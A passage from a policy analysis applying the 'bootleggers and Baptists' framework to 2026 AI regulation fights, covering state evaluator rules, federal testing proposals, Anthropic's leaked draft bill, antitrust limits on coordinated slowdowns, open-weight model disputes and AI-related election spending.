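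The evaluators are also potential bootleggers, like the companies that sold scrubbers in 1977, because the law would create demand for their work. The developer would usually pay them, which could make them reluctant to criticise it. Both Massachusetts texts require evaluators to be independent. Amendment 166 would also have barred people who worked on an evaluation from taking a job with that developer for a year. The Senate amendment has no such rule.

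Anthropic would probably find the evaluations easier than some rivals would. It says it already gives employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. This access is the best evidence that Anthropic would gain from the Massachusetts rule. The company was wary of SB 1047's audits in 2024. It may have changed its mind because outside testing had improved, because it was already paying for such testing, or both.

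Anthropic's employees also gave more than $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and political committees while legislators were considering the rules (Beale, 2026, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*). These were personal donations, and people who work on AI safety may well support safety laws for moral reasons, so the donations are weak evidence of the company's strategy.

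By early December the bill was still with a committee of three senators and three representatives, which had been trying since 30 July to reconcile the two chambers' versions. One of the six, Senator Barry Finegold, sponsored the AI rules (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Governor Maura Healey, who left the rules out of her original proposal, would also have to agree. The bill will expire if it doesn't pass by 5 January 2027. In November the House majority leader said he did not expect the legislature to finish all 13 of its stalled bills (Lisinski, 2026, *Lower your expectations*).

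### Competing for the advocates' approval

In Massachusetts, the safety groups Encode and Secure AI Project sided with Anthropic against OpenAI and Google. This is the kind of split within an industry that Sloboda described. It lets an AI safety group that finds one company's terms too weak go to another, a choice that Yandle's Baptists never had. The health groups that negotiated the tobacco law could deal only with Philip Morris, because its main rivals opposed the bill.

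Companies want the advocacy groups' approval because it makes them more credible to legislators and may help them attract customers and staff. If they compete for it, the winner should only have to offer slightly more than the runner-up, much as in an auction. Once OpenAI had accepted yearly audits in Illinois, supporting them no longer set Anthropic apart, and Anthropic later endorsed testing every six months. On this reasoning, the best way for advocates to get a stricter law is to persuade the more reluctant company to accept stricter requirements.

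The order of events fits this account, but the actions of two companies over a few months aren't enough to establish it. OpenAI may have changed its position to limit how strict regulation could become, and competition for the advocates' approval may have had little to do with it. In April it was backing a liability shield, and by August it was urging Massachusetts to copy the Illinois audits. Supporting a moderate law in one state gave it a respectable alternative to offer when another state considered a stricter one.

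An endorsement also costs a company nothing if the bill fails. If the Massachusetts bill expires in January, Anthropic will have earned the safety groups' goodwill without paying for any evaluations. Its commitment would be better tested if the rule passed, because the attorney general would then have to decide who counts as a qualified evaluator, and Anthropic could lobby for strict or loose standards.

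## Company proposals for federal testing and licensing of AI models

None of the state laws in California, New York and Illinois lets the government stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Since 2023 the heads of leading AI companies have at times asked Congress for rules that would allow this, such as a licence or a test that a model must pass before release. Such a rule could benefit an established company far more than a duty to publish a safety plan, because a competitor without permission couldn't sell its model.

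### Altman's licences and Andreessen's bootleggers

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI models above a certain capability level. The agency could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards, and outside experts would audit the models. Altman added that the rules should not slow small start-ups or open-source projects. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, proposed licences for powerful models and for the data centres that train them, according to Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*.

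The next month Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm that later fought SB 1047, published an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, that applied Yandle's labels to AI. He described the Baptists as people who sincerely feared the technology, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a cartel of government-approved AI companies from start-ups and open-source competitors. Andreessen argued that the bootleggers tend to win, citing the banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis, after which the biggest banks grew even bigger.

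Andreessen's argument about licences has some merit, because they restrict entry much as Stigler described. Altman proposed lighter treatment for small companies, but a start-up would still need a licence once it built a model good enough to compete with OpenAI's.

The usual reply is that a danger can be real even if someone profits from the rule against it. DuPont expected to make money from the end of CFCs, but CFCs were still destroying the ozone layer. Andreessen accepted that identifying the bootleggers did not settle whether the danger was real, and argued separately that fears of AI killing everyone were mistaken. A company's financial interest is a good reason to have someone else check its evidence and to read its proposed rule closely, but it is not evidence about what AI systems can do.

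Andreessen also suggested that people paid a salary to criticise AI are probably bootleggers. That reasoning would also classify a salaried Baptist minister as a bootlegger. Andreessen's firm had a large stake in AI companies that licensing might have burdened.

In 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. OpenAI had more competitors by then, so licensing rules that kept rivals out would have benefited it more than in 2023. His reversal is some evidence that his original proposal was not just an attempt to exclude rivals, although a new administration hostile to regulation had also made licensing much less popular to propose.

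### An FAA, a FINRA or an IAEA for AI

By the summer of 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all proposed outside testing of frontier models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in June that transparency laws were no longer enough. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model had shown that frontier AI posed a serious threat to computer security.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a testing system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Outside experts would test every AI model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. A federal agency could do the testing, or private organisations that the government authorised and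 inspected could do it.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares this plan with the other two. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a standards body like FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The industry would fund it and the federal government would oversee it. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could become a condition of selling a model. Altman, writing in the Financial Times, proposed an American-led forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The forum would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

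| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards | The federal government | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | An international forum led by the United States |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or developers if private organisations do the testing | The AI industry | Member governments, if it copies the IAEA |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above a computing threshold | Frontier developers, voluntarily at first | Countries and companies that want access to frontier models and markets |
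| Who could be kept out | Developers whose models fail | Uncertified companies, if review becomes mandatory | Uncertified countries and their companies |

All three plans could favour the companies that proposed them. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, draws an analogy to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that nobody can sell a generic version. But Amodei's plan lacks the protection for existing products that made the 2009 tobacco law so useful to cigarette makers. The government could reverse a release, so models already on sale would still be open to review.

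The body Hassabis proposed would probably be the easiest for companies to influence, since they would fund it. Google later published a more detailed version in which developers would certify their own models before a major release. Annual audits would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its own process. Because the government would have no general power to refuse a release, such a system could keep out few competitors and few dangerous models. A regulator needs that power to stop a reckless company, but the same power would make the rule valuable to the companies it approves.

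Altman's forum would use trade to pressure countries outside it, as the Montreal Protocol did. A country could escape the protocol's trade restrictions by giving up CFCs, which is fairly easy to verify. Deciding whether a country's AI is safe would take much more judgement, and an American-led forum might find it hard to judge Chinese companies fairly.

The cartel Andreessen describes would also need its members to agree on what they want. Meta rejects review before release, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has warned that delaying a model by even a month could cause the United States to lose its lead. Pielemeier and colleagues note that OpenAI's policy agenda would build up the government's existing testing centre but doesn't address whether the centre should be able to halt a release.

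### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals the company had been making since June. But the draft was much weaker than those proposals on several points.

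| Subject | Anthropic's proposals, June 2026 | Leaked draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | A government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects | Private organisations that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Independence | Detailed safeguards, including random assignment of evaluators | Developers may pay evaluators if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
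| Power to block a model | The government can block or reverse a release if the risks are unacceptable | The Commerce Department must convince a federal court that a very large risk is imminent |
| Grounds for blocking | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control |
| State laws | Congress should override them only with a strong federal law | Overrides state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |

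The court could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Anthropic took these figures from California law, where they help define the risks that a company's safety plan must cover. In the draft, they set the minimum harm that had to be at risk before the government could act. The word "imminent" may have mattered more than either number. If tests showed that a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon over a year, the danger would be foreseeable, but a judge might well find that it wasn't imminent.

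The Commerce Department would also have had to make its own case, separate from the evaluator's findings. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would not have had to defer to the department or the evaluator. It would have had to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

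*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft also barred other agencies and officials from suspending a model. State legislatures and courts could not have suspended one on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law, and said it made him "viscerally angry".

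Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, objected to the draft's lack of licensing for evaluators. He argued that evaluators would compete for developers' business by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, thought a law that overrode state safety rules should at least let federal regulators update the federal ones. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model.

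Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his reply. Cimino promised to revise the wording on state laws so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds, but defended the court's role on the grounds that the power to halt a model could be abused. He compared the procedure to the emergency orders courts issue over dangerous workplaces.

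Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who had already criticised the draft, replied that the comparison supported the other side, because a court can issue a temporary order against a dangerous workplace before it hears from the employer. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

Cimino's worry about abuse had some basis. That summer the Trump administration had intervened to restrict or delay access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and then to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself from an unpredictable government. That protection would have helped Anthropic a lot, but every other frontier developer would have had it too. It would not have raised rivals' costs, and self-certified evaluators are not much of a barrier to a start-up. The draft's critics feared that big companies would get weak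 rules that blocked stricter ones, whereas Andreessen had warned of strict rules that would shut out those companies' competitors.

### Whether the moral advocates walked out

Several safety advocates rejected Anthropic's draft but kept working with AI companies. Encode, which seems to have chosen its allies bill by bill, had sided with Anthropic in Massachusetts that summer and in July had endorsed a Senate bill on antitrust law that Google also supported.

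The advocates could reject the draft because they had an alternative. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the bill would have a federal official license auditors and require large developers to hire one to examine them twice a year. These auditors, unlike those in Illinois, would judge whether a company's safety framework was adequate.

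Safety advocates had not been entirely happy with that draft either. It would have overridden state laws for three years, and one safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its effect on state laws. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version as the FRONTIER Act in July, and by October Bullock and others were judging Anthropic's draft against it.

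Yandle expected bootleggers to examine wording closely, but in this case lawyers on the Baptist side did so. They criticized the draft in detail within a weekend of its publication and got a promise of changes. They could do this only because somebody leaked the draft, which members of Congress had been reading privately. Without the leak, advocates might have first seen its terms in a finished bill.

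### Why companies can't easily agree to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies slow the improvement of their models to give safety research time to catch up. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. As a next step, he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He warned that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

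Competitors who agree to hold back their products face a legal problem because they are doing what cartels do. An invented example with two companies shows why. Each has $20 billion a year in revenue and would spend $8 billion to train its next model. If only one trains a new model, it takes half of the other's customers. The table shows what the first company has left after paying for training.

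| | Its rival trains a new model | Its rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| It trains a new model | $12 billion | $22 billion |
| It waits | $10 billion | $20 billion |

Each company makes $2 billion more by training, whatever its rival does, so neither will wait alone. If they agree to wait together, each makes $20 billion instead of $12 billion. A company that fears its next model needs this agreement to stop, but a company that knows its next model is harmless would want it too, because it would make $8 billion more while customers go without a better product. The profits are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which kind of company is asking for the agreement.

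American courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms. But they treat an agreement to restrict output as illegal whatever the reasons for it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a formal pause might fall into this category. Even if a court did consider the reasons, it might not accept safety as a valid one. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

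Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a safety test stops work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little reason to expect the others to pause. Firm commitments, inspections and penalties would make the pause more reliable, but they would also be strong evidence of an illegal agreement.

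In September, customers or their lawyers had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI down and potentially harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

### The Banks–Schiff exemption

In July Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would exempt some cooperation on AI security from antitrust law. Banks's office presented it mainly as a defence against Chinese spying (*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). The bill's public supporters included Google, two technology trade groups, the Heritage Foundation, and two AI safety advocacy groups, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

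Much of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) is about sharing information, for example on attempts to steal a model. The bill also covers agreements to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI, but the summary of key provisions in Banks's press release does not mention these agreements.

Companies that wanted to delay a model together would have to notify the Justice Department first, describing the risk and the restriction. They would not have to wait for approval, and the public could not obtain the notice. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that reducing a listed security risk was essentially their only purpose, a test that an ordinary price-fixing agreement would fail.

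The press release says the bill "explicitly prohibits price-fixing", along with dividing up markets and other anticompetitive conduct. But the bill applies that prohibition only to the clause on sharing information, not to the clause on delays. This could matter for an agreement that has a real safety purpose but also benefits the companies commercially, such as two companies taking turns to release new models. If the companies proved their purpose, the Attorney General could still stop them by showing that the agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall, but not by showing that it raised prices. Extending the prohibition to delays would be a simple fix, and a company that wanted the exemption only for safety should have little reason to object.

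The companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow them to coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. An article in ProMarket warned that a security alliance among AI companies could become a front for a cartel, and suggested that the companies ask the Justice Department to review their plans in advance. Just Security objected that these reviews often take months, which is too slow in an emergency.

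Some lawyers doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. One position in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a debate hosted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, was that courts can already tell narrow, genuine safety cooperation from collusion. That may be true of sharing test results, but it is much less reassuring for a company considering a joint pause, which could spend years in court even if it eventually won.

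Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption and prefers a law that would require developers to stop when a model crosses a specified danger threshold. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. The government would also decide when the pause began and ended, and the rule would bind companies that had refused to join an agreement. A joint slowdown therefore needs some change in the law or its enforcement, but the companies don't have to set the terms.

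Amodei moved towards this approach at the end of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law that would include a waiting period before a company could use a new frontier model to help build the next one. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that Anthropic would start with a 14-day wait of its own, which might grow over time. In *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Parekh (2026) notes that the proposed legal wait was 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic was also delaying the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks.

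The legal wait would thus be four to six times as long as the one Anthropic accepted alone. The example of the two companies would lead us to expect this, since a wait puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its rivals have to wait too. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), a safety advocate who wants the race stopped altogether, found the 14 days inadequate almost beyond words.

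### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is still the main House bill on frontier AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. President Trump still opposed regulation at that point, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

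The antitrust bill has a House counterpart. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, September 2026) reported an attempt to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to anonymous sources cited by Punchbowl and relayed by Newsquawk (2026). It isn't clear whether Anthropic thought the bill too weak or too strict.

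Each of these bills will expire unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Several of the largest AI companies and many safety groups have spent much of 2026 asking for a federal law, but support from both has not been enough to produce one quickly. They agree that Congress should act but disagree about who should be able to block a model, and the president, who opposes regulation, can veto any bill that Congress passes.

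## Open-weight models and the coalition against AI safety rules

AI companies and safety groups have been arguing in Congress about the power to halt a dangerous model. That power works only if someone can switch the model off, and nobody can do that with an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained parameters, called weights. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and modify it. If the model later turns out to help people make weapons, the developer can't recall the copies, repair them or see who is using them.

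Open weights are also a commercial problem for companies that sell access to closed models. Suppose a business can do a job with an open model for $2 in computing costs, and thinks a closed model's better work is worth an extra $5. The closed model's owner can then charge at most $7. If a rule removes the open model, that limit no longer applies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all keep their best models closed, so a rule against open weights could please both them and people who sincerely fear a catastrophe. This makes it especially hard to tell whether such a rule is a safety measure or protectionism.

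### Rules that an open model can't obey

A legislator worried about misuse might require developers to monitor how people use their models, or to be able to withdraw them. The developer of a closed model can comply because every request passes through computers it controls, but an open-weight developer can't, even if its model is harmless. The 1977 scrubber rule had a similar flaw, since it made even power plants that burned clean coal install scrubbers.

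A performance standard would instead set a level of danger that no released model may exceed. Testers might check whether a model gives an amateur real help in making a dangerous virus. An open-weight model could pass if its developer had kept that knowledge out of it.

Open models would probably still fail such a test more often. A closed developer can put a filter in front of a dangerous model, and testers can judge the model and filter together. Testers of an open model have to assume somebody will strip out its safeguards, so they should try to remove them before grading it. A higher failure rate would then reflect a real difference in risk.

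| Rule | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Can comply | Can comply |
| Be able to shut down copies the developer controls | Can comply | Can comply, since downloaded copies don't count |
| Be able to shut down every copy | Can comply | Can't comply |
| Monitor all use for signs of misuse | Can comply | Can't comply once people download it |
| Pass a test of dangerous abilities before release | Complies if safe with its safeguards on | Complies if safe with its safeguards removed |

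Small changes in wording can decide which of these rules a bill contains. SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. Without that qualification, it would have banned open weights above its size threshold. (It would still have been awkward for open developers, who would have had to rule out an unreasonable risk of catastrophe without any control over what happened after release.)

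The same question could come up again. In October 2026, Anthropic promised to revise its draft federal bill so that states could still regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. If a state used this power to require developers to control every copy of a model, open-weight releases would be illegal there.

### The dispute over Chinese models

Much of the 2026 argument concerned distillation, or training one model on another's output, which takes far less computing power than training from scratch. In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information to detect Chinese companies that were distilling their models in violation of the terms of service, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Many of the accused companies publish their models' weights, so customers can get much of what a leading American model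 does for little more than the cost of running the open-weight model.

In July a Chinese open-weight model called Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models. Reports followed that US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July technology companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the campaign. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, notes that OpenAI and Google signed only days later, after news coverage had focused on their absence. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

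Axios reported that summer that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI, which has released an open model of its own, also said that openness was part of "democratizing access" but belonged within a national framework. It did not explain how that framework would work.

In a statement Anthropic published in July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would protect American AI companies from competition but would do nothing about criminals or the Chinese army. He wanted the government to keep advanced chips out of China, crack down on large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

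The letter's signatories admitted that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in an open model. Amodei doubted that this would hold in general. He worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Both arguments may be right about their own examples, since a company can often repair a software flaw within days, but vaccinating a population takes much longer.

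Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can study and modify open models much more freely than closed ones. The letter made a similar case for start-ups, which can build on an open model without training their own or paying the price of a frontier model for every task.

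Open-model advocates also feared that treating distillation as theft would in practice restrict models built without it. That seems plausible, because a small developer could struggle to prove where its model's abilities came from. The law firm Mishcon de Reya added that AI companies had themselves faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books. It also argued that keeping AI from certain countries may be sound American policy but is not a safety argument.

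Anthropic's commercial interest is clearest in the case of distillation. A rule against distillation would protect the leading companies' investments even when the copied model was harmless, and would do nothing about a dangerous model trained from scratch. Amodei replies that distillation lets companies backed by an authoritarian state partly evade the limits on chips. That is a serious reason, but the rule would still be worth a lot of money to Anthropic.

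His opposition to a ban, however, is moderate evidence of good faith, since a ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. It is only moderate because a company can safely oppose a ban that most of its industry is already fighting.

No binding American limit on open weights seems to have followed. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers 2026) still treated a ban as hypothetical on 4 November. The state laws on frontier AI require the same disclosures from open and closed developers, and none forbids publishing weights. The companies' letter may have helped prevent a ban, but even Anthropic opposed one, so it is hard to say whose opposition mattered.

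In June the government used export controls against particular AI models for the first time, barring foreign access to two of Anthropic's closed models. Anthropic couldn't practically sort users of a shared cloud service by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to The Next Web. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reports that the restrictions increased business interest in open alternatives. An open-weight developer could therefore be the bootlegger behind a rule that applies only to closed models.

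### Sacks and Amodei on regulatory capture

In August, the investor Gavin Baker said on the podcast *All-In* that he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this nonsense. David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast and formerly President Trump's "AI czar", repeated his accusation that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture by using fear of AI to obtain rules that only it could easily follow. He argued that this would eliminate start-ups and open-source models.

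Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while advantaging smaller competitors". Amodei pointed out that many of the rules Anthropic had favoured exempted companies with low revenue or training costs, or covered only the most advanced models. Sacks replied that a "DMV for AI", named after the offices that issue American driving licences, would make companies queue for approval of their models and handicap the United States against China.

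The state laws support Amodei's argument. California, New York and Illinois all apply their main requirements only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and none makes developers wait for approval before release. The Massachusetts amendment whose terms match those Anthropic endorsed would have covered some start-ups through its $1 billion spending test, but hardly small ones. Anthropic also isn't the only company able to follow these rules, since OpenAI supported the Illinois law too.

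Still, the exemptions do Anthropic little harm. In August its annualized revenue was about $65 billion, so a company at the $500 million threshold was less than 1 percent of its size. A start-up would have lost its exemption by the time it took a serious share of Anthropic's customers, and it could probably afford the paperwork by then. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 2 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold.

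Sacks has a better case against the federal testing system that Amodei proposed in June, because that system has no exemption for developers with low revenue. A queue for tests would do more harm to a start-up with one model than to a company that could keep selling its older ones. The government's power to reverse a release would have little effect once people had downloaded the weights, so a sensible regulator might demand more evidence of safety before approving an open model.

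Even so, the plan doesn't amount to the capture Sacks described. Academics and small companies whose models fall below the plan's computing threshold would be exempt from the tests, and Anthropic's own models would have to pass them. Whether the system favoured Anthropic would depend largely on standards that nobody has written yet. The weaker draft bill that leaked in October fits his description even less.

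Kahn sided mostly with Amodei, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He conceded that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison works for rules that add a cost, such as an audit, but not for a requirement that developers be able to recall every copy of a model, because developers of open-weight models could never comply.

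### Who profits from lighter rules

Sacks's side of the argument also has bootleggers, among them five companies that signed the July letter. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, and a customer who gets a model free has more left to spend on chips. Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computers that run the models. Meta has published the weights of many of its models and opposes government review before release. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that could build on open models or compete with the largest developers.

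Nonprofits such as EleutherAI, a research group, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, also signed the letter. They are closer to Baptists, because they had been promoting openness long before Kimi K3 appeared. Companies and advocates signing the same letter is an example of what Smith and Yandle called the cooperative mode.

The letter also shows where the partners' interests diverge. Its signatories asked the government to leave developers free to publish weights and to help start-ups and researchers pay for computing. They did not ask it to require developers to publish weights. Someone who cared most about open science might well want the leading companies to open their best models to researchers, but OpenAI and Google would have been much less likely to sign a letter asking for that.

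Open science is only one of the moral arguments against AI safety rules. Some people object to regulation in general because they value liberty. Others fear concentrated power, and Sacks argued that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports that Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist, said in September that what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing was "very dangerous" and could produce an oligopoly. Lonsdale invests in Anthropic and would profit from such an oligopoly, which makes him more credible on this point. But he also runs a firm that invests in other technology companies, and he has helped pay for the campaign against stricter rules.

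Nearly everyone in the dispute appeals to competition with China. Sacks used it to argue against testing, the letter's signatories used it to defend American open models, and Amodei used it to argue for limits on chip sales that would reduce Nvidia's revenue. China's progress may be a good reason for any of these policies. But each company emphasises the version of the argument that suits its own products, so the argument is little help in judging who is sincere.

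### Money in the 2026 elections

The largest campaign organisation on the side of lighter rules was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. It wanted pre-emption, meaning a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Its donors are potential bootleggers in the ordinary sense, since they supported a rule they could profit from. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the biggest donors.

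Meta put $65 million into its own committees, which had returned $25 million of it by the end of August, according to *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). Brockman reportedly cancelled a further $25 million that he had planned to give to Leading the Future.

Public First, on the other side, wanted stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February, a quarter of the $80 million the group said it had raised by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Amodei also gave $1 million personally. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the group's nonprofit arm from using the company's money on elections. This restriction matters less than it seems to, because the group can use Anthropic's money for its other work and spend more of its other donations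 on campaigns.

| | Leading the Future | Meta's committees | Public First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman, Lonsdale | Meta | Anthropic |
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook | Candidates friendly to AI | Stronger safeguards |
| Money | Over $100 million raised by June | $65 million, less $25 million refunded | $80 million raised by June |

The opponents of regulation raised more money than its supporters but spent less in the primaries. By late June, "pro-innovation" groups had spent $22 million and "pro-safety" groups nearly $28 million, according to Fortune (2026). The contest differed in this way from the one Horpedahl studied in Arkansas, which was between rich companies and poor churches.

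A large share of that money went into one Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law and also campaigned on AI safety, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) and Stan report. The attacks also made Bores nationally known.

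Its overall record looks much better than that. At one point, 25 of the 28 candidates it supported had won their primaries, according to CNBC. But White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that such figures mislead, because a super PAC can raise its win rate by giving modest sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods the AI groups copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races.

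In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The competitive race it spent the most on was the South Carolina Senate election, where it supported the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Stan puts the network's spending there at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nearly $4.1 million of AI money.

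Public First's results were mixed. In Colorado it spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman who lost his seat. It also spent $960,000 helping an Alabama Republican win a primary, but he lost the general election in a district redrawn to favour his party.

In the closest races, most Republicans backed by AI money from either side lost, according to a count by Fortune that Stan cites. Democrats won control of Congress that year, and national politics probably explains more of these results than AI money does. Voters also had their own complaints about AI, and rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Those votes are not an endorsement of the safety groups' proposals, because a voter who objects to a nearby data centre may have no opinion about catastrophic risk. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

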